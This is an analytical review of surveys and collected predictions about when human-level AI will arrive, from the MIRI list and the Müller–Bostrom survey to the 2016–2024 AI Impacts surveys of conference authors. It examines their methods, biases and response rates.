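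If the gap is real, it could be because AGI researchers know the problem better, because they underestimate how long their own projects will take, or because optimists choose to join the field. Grace looked for evidence in the shapes of the groups' curves. Underestimation might shorten every predicted wait by the same fraction, while selection would make AGI researchers look like the most optimistic portion of AI researchers. Better knowledge might narrow the range of dates that AGI researchers predict, or leave some dates that none of them predict. But all three explanations lead to similar curves, and all of them roughly fit. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* finds that the gap grows from about five years among the most optimistic members of each group to sixty or more among the least optimistic. Either proportionally shorter waits or selection would produce that pattern.

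### Kruel's interviews

Most of the researchers in this table gave a date because Kruel asked for one in an interview. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, 20 of the 37 interviewees gave years by which they thought AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The median years were 2025, 2035 and 2070.

MIRI's list contains those twenty people and seven others who gave enough detail. AI Impacts classed ten of the 27 as AGI researchers, 13 as other AI researchers, one as a futurist and three as none of these. If these counts and those in the table refer to the same version of the list, Kruel's interviews supply 23 of the 29 statements by researchers since 2000, and 27 of the 41 from all groups. The medians of 2033 and 2051 therefore come mostly from one informal set of interviews.

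One advantage of interviews over questionnaires is that people can explain how they understood the question. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) quotes two of Kruel's interviewees. Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean an AI that processes information by roughly the same principles as humans, even if its abilities differ. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. In a survey with no room for comment, the two would have appeared to be forecasting the same event.

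### Volunteered dates and survey answers

AI Impacts expects people who volunteer predictions to name earlier dates than people who answer surveys. Authors and publishers like surprising claims, and someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. People who expect AI later may also not mention it. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will probably mention it, and a collector will record their predictions, but the others may never bring it up.

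To estimate the size of the effect, AI Impacts compared the median predictions in several surveys with those of similar people on the MIRI list. When a survey's respondents came from two groups, AI Impacts used the range between the groups' medians.

| Survey | Median of similar statements | Survey median | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | 11 years later |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | 2 years earlier |
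| AGI-09 | 2033 | 2040 | 7 years later |
| Winter Intelligence | 2033–2062 | 2050 | Within the range |
| Klein | 2030–2062 | 2050 | Within the range |
| AI@50 | 2051–2062 | 2056 | Within the range |
| Bainbridge | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years later |

AI Impacts concludes that the dates predicted in surveys are roughly a decade later than those in public statements. In a separate summary, it puts the gap at zero to two decades and calls the comparison "rough and non-rigorous".

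The evidence for a ten-year gap is weaker than it looks in the table. In the first two rows, AI Impacts is largely comparing Kruel's interviewees with themselves, so the differences probably come more from coding and from who gave usable answers than from volunteering. In the Bainbridge row, it uses 2062 as the median for "others", although its table of group medians gives 2101. With 2101, the predictions of Bainbridge's respondents would be 16 years earlier than those of similar people on the list, instead of 23 years later. The only other survey with a clear difference is AGI-09, at seven years, and ten of the 13 people its respondents are compared with were also answering Kruel.

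The true gap could also be larger. Survey respondents often gave their actual 50% year, but a statement's minimum probable year can be much later than the speaker's 50% year. Correcting for this would make the statements' dates earlier and leave the survey dates unchanged.

In *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a 2013 post written on Sotala's behalf, Armstrong compared the list with Michie's poll and found that the people polled looked considerably more pessimistic. AI Impacts objects that most of the statements came decades after the poll, so the two groups differed in much more than whether they had volunteered their predictions. There are good reasons to expect volunteered dates to be early, but nobody has measured the effect well with this list.

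### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

Sceptics sometimes suspect forecasters of predicting that exciting technologies will arrive just before their own deaths. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, partly after Pattie Maes of MIT. Maes had reportedly looked at people who publicly predicted that humans would one day download their minds into computers. Each expected this to happen around the time they would turn seventy, though according to Kelly, nobody kept the data.

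If AI forecasters tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, older people would expect it sooner. A 30-year-old who expected to live to 80 would predict AI in 50 years, and a 60-year-old would predict it in 20. In the MIRI list, the correlation between age and predicted years to AI is -0.017, which is practically zero. With a sample of only 65, a true correlation anywhere between about -0.26 and 0.23 could plausibly produce that result, so a strong tendency is ruled out but a mild one is still possible.

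Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea by comparing the date for AI in 55 predictions with their estimate of when the person who made each one would die. Only 12 of the dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been evenly scattered over the thirty years before and after the expected death, about 18% would have fallen in that range.

Maes may still have been right about the people she studied. AI Impacts notes that a person hoping to escape death has an obvious reason to want mind uploading within their lifetime, while human-level AI would not directly save anyone. It treats the result as evidence that wishful thinking in general does not strongly influence AI predictions. That conclusion is a little too broad, because people could also want AI to arrive during their careers or before a grant runs out, and a test based on life expectancy would miss both.

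### AI in about twenty years

Another common suspicion is that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away. That is soon enough to make their work seem relevant, and they will probably have retired before anyone can prove the date wrong. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this suspicion. Of the 95 predictions, 34, or over a third, put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead.

AI Impacts accepts that there is weak evidence of predictions clustering around twenty years away, but sees little evidence that bias causes it. People who expected AI in 17 or 24 years might well round to twenty. Predictions from any group whose members roughly agree will also cluster around some range of dates.

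Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, which raises the question of whether asking experts is useful. They counted 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) that put AGI 16 to 25 years away. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) added that the dates within each group were about equally spread out, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years when dates after 2100 were excluded.

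The comparison rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column headed "expert authority", which recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. It marked experts who relied on intuition and gave no reasons, along with non-experts who relied on expert opinion. An AI researcher who offered an argument or a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good each counted as both an expert and a non-expert, because they had given reasons for some predictions and not for others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

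Armstrong then recounted the predictions using AI Impacts' four groups.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Researchers of both kinds were more likely than "others" to expect AI fairly soon, and less likely to put it more than 75 years away. Armstrong thought every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, but he called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 people, which would make the 13% for "others" a single person. The recount removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference, but it doesn't show that experts are more accurate, since the same pattern could arise if optimists were more likely to go into AI.

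Armstrong and Sotala also distrusted experts for a reason that the spreadsheet error does not affect. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart, so many of the dates must be badly wrong. AI Impacts agrees that many individual predictions must be wrong but thinks the group's combined forecast could still be informative. Nobody can check this while most of the predicted dates lie in the future.

### Comparing old predictions with new ones

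By 2012, the dates of 15 of the 95 predictions had passed without human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala found that these failed predictions had placed AI about as far in the future as the full list did, and inferred that recent forecasters were probably repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that this inference is backwards.

Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict when AI will arrive, with one saying it will take 10 years, one 20 and one 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predicted dates have passed without AI. Three of those six were ten-year predictions, two were twenty-year and one was thirty-year. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but a third of the full list, even though forecasters behaved identically in all three years. Because short predictions fail sooner,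 the failed predictions should have a shorter average wait than the full list if forecasters' habits stay the same. If the waits are similar in both groups, later forecasters must have been choosing shorter waits than earlier ones did.

AI Impacts preferred to compare older and newer predictions directly, and found that people before and after 2000 predicted similar waits for AI. The shares of the two groups expecting AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait was only 0.13. But most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of one another, so the list provides little evidence about longer trends.

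The six predictions from before 1980 look rasher. The median predicted wait across the list was 30 years, and all six were shorter. If each were equally likely to fall above or below the median, all six would fall below it one time in 64, or 1.6%. But six people are very few, and the list could easily have missed their more cautious colleagues. Armstrong (2012) notes in *AI timeline predictions* that early sceptics often declared AI impossible, which gave the compilers no date to record, whereas later sceptics were more likely to say "in a century or two". In Michie's much larger poll, the median predicted wait was 50 years.

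Forecasters who keep predicting the same wait as the decades pass may be ignoring what has happened in the meantime. AI Impacts considers the repetition weak evidence against them, because some reasonable beliefs imply the same wait whenever the forecast is made. For example, someone who thinks AI has a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year, provided it hasn't arrived already, will always put the 50% date about thirty years ahead, and could say "thirty years" in both 1985 and 2005 without contradiction.

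## The Müller and Bostrom survey of 2012 and 2013

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford, gathered 170 of the predictions in AI Impacts' collection. Their survey became a standard citation for what AI experts expect, partly because Bostrom used it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion guide to the book, repeats the survey's three best-known figures: a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

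Those years are the medians for all 170 people together. In three of the four groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed, the median 50% year was 2048 or later.

### The question about dates

Müller and Bostrom wanted to "gauge the perception" of AI's future among people in the field, and stressed that they were not seeking well-founded predictions. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as AI that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and asked for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI existing. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never".

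This assumption, like the similar condition in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 poll, probably makes the answers somewhat earlier than the dates people expected. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2050 if science continues undisturbed, but also sees a 20% chance that a catastrophe will stop research before HLMI arrives. The respondent's overall probability of HLMI by 2050 is then 40%, but the survey records 2050 as the 50% year.

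### The four groups

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from several groups to fill in an online questionnaire. The philosophy group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* describes this group as a fairly even mixture of philosophers, computer scientists and others, judging by the list of speakers. The AGI group had attended two meetings in 2012, one on AGI and one on its impacts. The Greek group belonged to the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.

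For the top-100 group, Müller and Bostrom emailed the hundred most cited living AI authors, according to Microsoft's academic search engine in May 2013. They urged these researchers to reply even if the researchers thought the exercise was futile or misguided. Members of this group tended to be older and based in the United States.

The median years below come from Müller and Bostrom's own paper.

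| Group | Answered | Response rate | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Top-100 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

AI Impacts lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the top-100 group, but these are the pooled figures, repeated in the wrong row of its table. The mistake makes the group's 50% year ten years too early. It dates back to at least the 2014 discussion guide. The survey's results page on the PT-AI website and Muehlhauser both agree with the paper.

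### Why the pooled median is 2040

The AGI group supplied 42% of the answers, because its members had by far the highest response rate, while the top-100 group supplied 17%. Averaging the four groups' medians gives each group equal weight. This leaves the 10% year at 2022, but moves the 50% year from 2040 to 2047 and the 90% year from 2075 to 2077.

Changing the weights accounts for only part of those seven years. Averaging the four 50% medians in proportion to the groups' actual sizes gives 2045, already later than the pooled median. An average of medians often differs from the median of everyone's answers, so an exact reweighting would require the individual replies.

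The pooled median, the survey's best-known number, may also be unstable. Sandberg and Bostrom found that people in their 2011 poll mostly answered in whole decades. If respondents did the same here, the median would be 2040 when 51% of them named 2040 or earlier, and 2050 when only 49% did. A few more replies from Greece could then have moved the median by ten years.

### Disagreement within the groups

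Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu expected HLMI between 2017 and 2025 because he thought neuroscientists would soon work out the brain's remaining principles. Robert Wenzel, who had been going to conferences since the 1990s, had seen no significant progress in that time. Both explained their views in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page of respondents' remarks.

Müller and Bostrom measured the disagreement with means and standard deviations.

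| Group | Mean 50% year | Standard deviation | Mean 90% year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 2092 | 166 years | 2247 | 515 years |
| AGI | 2073 | 144 years | 2130 | 202 years |
| Greek | 2097 | 200 years | 2292 | 675 years |
| Top-100 | 2072 | 110 years | 2168 | 342 years |
| All | 2081 | 153 years | 2183 | 396 years |

These numbers are hard to interpret because respondents could give any year from 2012 to 5000. If 25 members of the Greek group had given 2093 as their 90% year and the other had given 5000, the standard deviation would have been about 570 years, not far below the actual figure. So the large standard deviations show that a few people gave very distant dates, but they are a poor measure of how far apart typical answers were.

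Two people answered "never" for the 10% year, seven for the 50% year and 28, or 16.5%, for the 90% year. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages. If they also left them out of the medians, 2075 is the median of the 142 remaining answers for the 90% year, and only about 42% of all respondents were 90% confident of HLMI by then. Excluding the seven "never" answers for the 50% year makes much less difference.

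Some respondents also seem to have contradicted themselves. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, about 18%, or around thirty people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet most of them apparently went on to give a year by which HLMI had a 10% chance of existing. Cognitive science was the most popular approach, at 48%. Artificial neural networks, the basis of today's language models, came fourth at 40%.

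### Superintelligence and its consequences

Müller and Bostrom next asked respondents how soon after HLMI they expected machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median respondent gave a 10% chance of this within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within thirty. Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI.

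The AGI group was again much more confident than the others. Its median probability for superintelligence within thirty years was 90%, compared with 60% in the philosophy group, 55% in the Greek group and 50% in the top-100 group of most cited researchers.

In the last question on AI, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. The table gives the average probabilities.

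| Group | Extremely good | Good on balance | Roughly neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Top-100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three, based on the 31% in the bottom row. The philosophy and AGI groups gave about 35% and the other two about 20%, so the overall figure depends heavily on who replied. Even in the top-100 group, more than half of respondents gave the two bad outcomes a combined chance of at least 15%, as Dafoe and Russell point out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

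Müller and Bostrom presented these answers as views on the impact of superintelligence, but the question was about HLMI. Some respondents seem to have had more ordinary problems in mind. In the PT-AI comments, one worried that a few owners of the technology would become extremely rich while most people had very little, and another wondered what people would do with all their free time. Tom Ziemke, who did not believe in HLMI, found it odd that sceptics had to assume its existence to answer, and thought this would make the results hard to interpret.

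### Who chose to answer

People who consider HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, may also be less willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. This would cause non-response bias, a distortion in the results when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Müller and Bostrom raised this problem and quoted Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for criticising AI, who had been a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference. Dreyfus had refused to respond to "such a biased questionnaire" and considered it a waste of time.

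To find out what the majority who had not responded thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy group and 17 from the top-100 group, and pressed them by email to reply. Three did. The two from the top-100 group expected HLMI earlier than their colleagues, giving it a 50% chance by 2025 on average. The one from the philosophy group expected it later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but admitted that the sample was too small to judge confidently. The three are also the wrong sample for the purpose, since the other 25 still did not reply, and someone as hostile as Dreyfus would presumably be among those 25.

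Müller and Bostrom did not follow up the AGI group, partly because it already seemed biased towards early dates. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests using the gap between the selected group and neighbouring groups as a rough upper limit on this sort of bias. Here the AGI group's 50% year is eight to ten years earlier than the others'. Some of that gap could come from real knowledge, and the comparison can't detect optimism that AI researchers of all kinds share.

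Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. In early 2017, Walsh put the same question, with the same definition of HLMI, to 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of the news site *The Conversation*. The readers had followed a link in an article about a computer beating top poker players.

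| Respondents | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom, top-100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Walsh, AI authors | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh, robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Walsh, readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Müller and Bostrom's pooled 50% year is almost the same as the Walsh readers' and two decades earlier than the AI authors'. This is fairly good evidence that the 2040 figure did not represent mainstream AI research. The comparison with the top-100 group is weaker evidence, since a median from 29 people could easily be several years off. The two surveys also gave respondents different options. Walsh's respondents chose from six years between 2025 and 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between the options. The 90% years of 2109 and 2118 fall in the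 open-ended "after 2100", so they should not be taken as precise.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried a different check in March 2016. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of the 193 fellows of a leading AI association answered one question about when "we will achieve Superintelligence". None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% "never". Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and argued that few experts saw AI as a threat.

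Dafoe and Russell replied that the two surveys agreed. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had also put their 50% year more than 25 years away, even though they were asked about HLMI, a lower bar than the superintelligence in Etzioni's poll. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in that poll and was still worried about the risk. Dafoe and Russell are right about the dates, though the 25% who answered "never" in Etzioni's poll are harder to reconcile with the earlier results. They also quote Bostrom as thinking that his own survey's medians gave too little probability to late arrival.

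Other writers avoided the problem of the pooled sample by using only the answers from the most cited researchers. Muehlhauser did this in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014), though he doubted that people who build practical AI systems are good at long-term forecasting. He later judged the top-100 group to be the only one in any survey up to then without serious sampling problems. He wanted someone to repeat the survey every three to five years, perhaps with the top 300 authors and a better response rate.

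### What counts as "most human professions"

Müller and Bostrom noticed that more comments were about the difficulty of asking good questions than about the difficulty of predicting. In the PT-AI comments, Rolf Pfeifer was unsure what "most human professions" meant, and added that the professions would have changed completely by the time HLMI arrived. Caspar Bowden asked whether the definition required robots, since an AI without a body could be an accountant but not a tennis player.

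One anonymous respondent thought machines might already have reached the milestone if a separate system for each profession was enough. The answer then depended on how one divided up the professions, because "scientist" could be one profession or hundreds. Mark Bishop read the same words as requiring one machine to master most professions at once. He could not imagine that, so he felt forced to answer "never", even though he could imagine machines matching people in particular jobs. The two could have given these opposite answers even if they agreed entirely about the future of AI.

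Muehlhauser gave an example of a more precise definition, under which an HLMI would have to match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Someone interested in jobs might prefer 70% of occupations, a year of training and the same cost as a person. Müller and Bostrom's wording fits both versions, although a machine could meet the first long before it was cheap enough to meet the second. The surveyors who questioned AI conference authors from 2016 onwards did set a condition on cost, and they also asked about every task instead of most professions.

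## Surveys of authors at AI conferences from 2016 onwards

Müller and Bostrom's pooled result depended heavily on which groups they invited and how many in each group replied. In 2016, Grace and several colleagues used a simpler rule, inviting people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the previous year, whether or not they had ever shown an interest in AGI. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2022, 2023 and 2024 under the name Expert Survey on Progress in AI.

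Conferences publish lists of their authors, so surveyors who select people from those lists know exactly whom they are trying to reach. They can look up people who did not reply, and they can select people the same way years later to see whether opinion has changed. They also have little room to favour people whose views they already know. But publishing a paper is weak evidence of foresight. Someone who wrote one paper on sorting photographs is eligible for the survey. This method also leaves out engineers who train an AI company's best models but never publish.

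### How the 2023 survey worked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey, the largest in the series. The team started with everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six venues: the leading machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. This produced about 21,800 names. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. For the 2022 survey, it had invited only a random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors, because it was sharing the addresses with another survey.

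Before sending the invitations, the team tested new questions on AI researchers and students. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, these volunteers said aloud what they thought each question meant. Such interviews can expose ambiguities like the one in "most human professions", which Müller and Bostrom's respondents pointed out only after that survey had gone out.

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, to avoid particularly attracting people who worry about AI. It did link to the earlier surveys, so recipients who followed the links could have learned more.

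The team also tested whether payment would raise the response rate. It offered 5% of the people on its list $50, or a charity donation of the same amount, and offered another 5% nothing. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. It sent the main invitations on 15 October 2023, followed them with four reminders in eight days, and closed the survey on 24 October.

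The survey received responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those with working addresses, and 95% of them reached the end. It gave each person a random selection of the questions, which kept the questionnaire short and still left a random sample answering each question. For example, each respondent considered four of 39 specific tasks, so each task received around 250 estimates. The survey also randomly gave half of the respondents fixed-years questions and the other half fixed-probabilities questions.

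AI Impacts reports that, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The most skipped question, about when AI could take over the job of AI researcher, had a 90% answer rate. AI Impacts was replying to some critics who saw the smaller numbers beside individual questions and concluded that many respondents had skipped them.

The team discarded some answers from 206 people who gave probabilities that fell over time. An event cannot be less likely to have happened by 2043 than by 2033, so these people had either misread the question or answered carelessly. The team kept people who answered "never" and recorded their answer as 100 million years. Müller and Bostrom had left such people out of their averages.

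### What the surveys forecast

The surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what is feasible rather than what businesses have adopted. As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, they assume that science continues without major disruption, but HLMI is a much harder milestone than that survey's, which covers only "most human professions".

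| Survey | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | 10% year | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 |

The years come from an aggregate forecast, which the team made by fitting a curve to each person's answers and then averaging the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. The team first reported the 2022 result as 2059, and it became 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning.

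The 2023 survey also repeated Hanson's question about past progress. In the median projection, human-level performance in a respondent's own area was 19 years away, not far from the 24 years the team got by asking about HLMI directly. That projection assumes constant progress, but 60% of respondents said their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it, and only 17% said the first half. The median respondent had been in the area for only five years, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

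Respondents were less sure than those in Müller and Bostrom's survey that superintelligence would soon follow HLMI. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 60% chance that AI vastly better than people at all professions would exist within thirty years of HLMI. The equivalent figure in the earlier survey was 75%, even though that survey counted the thirty years from a less capable machine.

Three other research groups surveyed AI researchers between the 2016 and 2022 surveys and got mostly similar results. In early 2017, the AI conference authors Walsh surveyed gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, the same year as in the 2016 survey. The match is partly a coincidence, because Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's milestone, which is easier than the one in the 2016 survey.

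In 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and two colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of the tasks people do for pay within 25 years (by 2043), and 99% of them within 50 years (by 2068). People at the one conference that specialised in human-level AI gave earlier dates than people at the other two, as AGI researchers had in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

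In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML to take a survey, and 524 (20%) took part. The respondents' aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker. Authors at AI conferences kept giving dates around 2060 between 2016 and 2022, under several definitions, which makes the 2023 result of 2047 stand out more.

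### Why the forecast moved 13 years

The 2022 and 2023 surveys were only fourteen months apart. In that time OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, other companies released competing models, thousands of people signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. These events probably led respondents to change their predicted dates, but the surveys don't show how much of the change was due to better AI and how much to increased public discussion of it.

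The wider set of venues does not explain the change. About 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences in the 2022 survey, and Grace and colleagues found that this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. As a rough check, suppose this group had still expected HLMI in 2060 and the aggregate were a simple average. The other 42% would have needed to expect it in about 2029, only six years after the survey, to bring the average down to 2047.

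An influx of newcomers is also an unlikely cause. Many people must have taken up AI research because of ChatGPT, and they may well be more excited about it than earlier researchers. But the survey invited people who had published during 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, so almost all of those invited were already in the field.

Chance is also a poor explanation for the difference between the two years. Among people who received the fixed-probabilities question, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times. The fixed-years question usually produces later dates, but even the people who received it in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, less than the 37 years for all respondents combined in 2022.

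The 13-year shift in the 50% year exaggerates how much people changed their minds. The 2022 aggregate forecast reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. If it had risen in a straight line between those points, it would have been at about 33% in 2047. The 2023 forecast reached 50% in 2047, so the average respondent raised the chance of HLMI by that year by something like 17 percentage points. When a probability curve rises slowly, a moderate change in probabilities moves the 50% year a long way. The 10% year, where the curve is steeper, moved by only two years.

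Respondents also changed their minds much less about specific tasks. The two surveys shared 32 tasks, including folding laundry and writing a good high school history essay. The forecasts moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average change was one year. Most of these tasks were forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. But HLMI's date moved by about a third of the remaining wait, and the same proportional change would have moved a task eight years away by nearly three years. The team also kept tasks from the 2016 survey that AI systems might already have mastered, and forecasts for those could hardly move. Even so, respondents seem to have revised their expectations for AI in general more than their expectations for particular abilities.

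### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey for a fourth time in 2024 and released the results after October 2025. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that their predicted dates moved earlier again. The respondents had all published at top AI venues. AI Impacts describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

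Researchers gave the new dates in 2024, before AI systems began to prove famous conjectures or write most of the leading laboratories' code, so their answers are already an outdated guide to what researchers believe at the end of 2026.

### Differences between groups of researchers

Forecasts differ most clearly by where respondents took their first degree. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. In 2016 and 2022, respondents with Asian first degrees also gave earlier dates than those with North American ones. Nobody has established why. The groups may work on different problems, hear different public discussions of AI or read the questions differently.

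The headline year therefore depends partly on where the respondents studied. If the share with Asian first degrees rose from 40% to 60% and nobody changed their mind, the average date would move about two years earlier. But this cannot account for the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023. Even if nobody in the 2022 sample had studied in Asia and everybody in the 2023 sample had, the date would have moved only 11 years earlier.

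Respondents also differed on the consequences of HLMI. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad. People who had thought more about the risks of AI gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, while seniority made little difference.

Researchers seem to underestimate how much they disagree with one another. In the 2023 survey, 44% of respondents said their own view of when HLMI will arrive differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's, and only 10% said it differed "a lot". Yet individual forecasts ranged from a few years to never.

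### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the people with working addresses did not respond to the 2023 survey. In January 2024, a reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the results, objected that a survey with such a low response rate had doubtful value. The reader argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about risks from AI, so they may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

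In the October 2025 reply to critics, Grace calls the response rate normal for a survey of this size. The median across 199 online surveys was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%. A larger survey of AI researchers by University College London had a 4% response rate. These comparisons are fair, but they do not answer the objection, because the people who respond can be unusual even when the response rate is normal.

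Better evidence comes from comparing respondents with a large number of non-respondents, whose available details the team looked up. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and people with first degrees from Asia at about 84%. Most other groups responded at similar rates.

These known gaps in response rates have little effect on the average forecast, and any effects they have are in opposite directions. Women made up about a tenth of the people the team was trying to reach, so at 66% of the overall response rate they would make up 6.6% of the respondents. Even if women expected HLMI twenty years later than men, which AI Impacts does not report, correcting for the missing 3.4 percentage points would make the average date only about eight months later. If half of all the authors took their first degree in Asia, that group would make up 42% of the respondents. Correcting for the missing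 eight points, with a gap of 11 years between the groups' forecasts, would make the average date about eleven months earlier.

It is much harder to check whether people's opinions about AI affected their decision to respond, because researchers can't look up non-respondents' opinions as they can their degrees. If non-respondents would have given HLMI a 40% chance by 2047 on average, instead of the respondents' 50%, the figure for the whole population would be 41.5%, because non-respondents outnumber respondents by more than five to one. A moderate difference of opinion like this would matter far more than the shortage of women or of people who studied in Asia.

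Grace gives several reasons to think that the difference is small. Most recipients could not have known that the survey covered human extinction, because the invitation did not mention it. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, having seen at most three pages of questions. If the subject annoyed people, one would expect some of them to give up partway through, but almost nobody who started answering did.

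That last point applies to 2023 but not to 2022, when 27% of respondents didn't finish the survey. If people who found the questions silly tended to quit early, the 2022 answers to later questions could overrepresent those who took the subject seriously.

Recipients may also have recognised Grace or the organisations behind the survey, some of which have links to people who work on AI risk. In 2022 Grace sent some invitations with different logos, including those of FHI, MIRI and AI Impacts, and some with none. Each version got a response rate of 8 to 9% before reminders. Grace was also changing other parts of the invitation, and says this was not a careful experiment, but a strong effect would probably have been visible.

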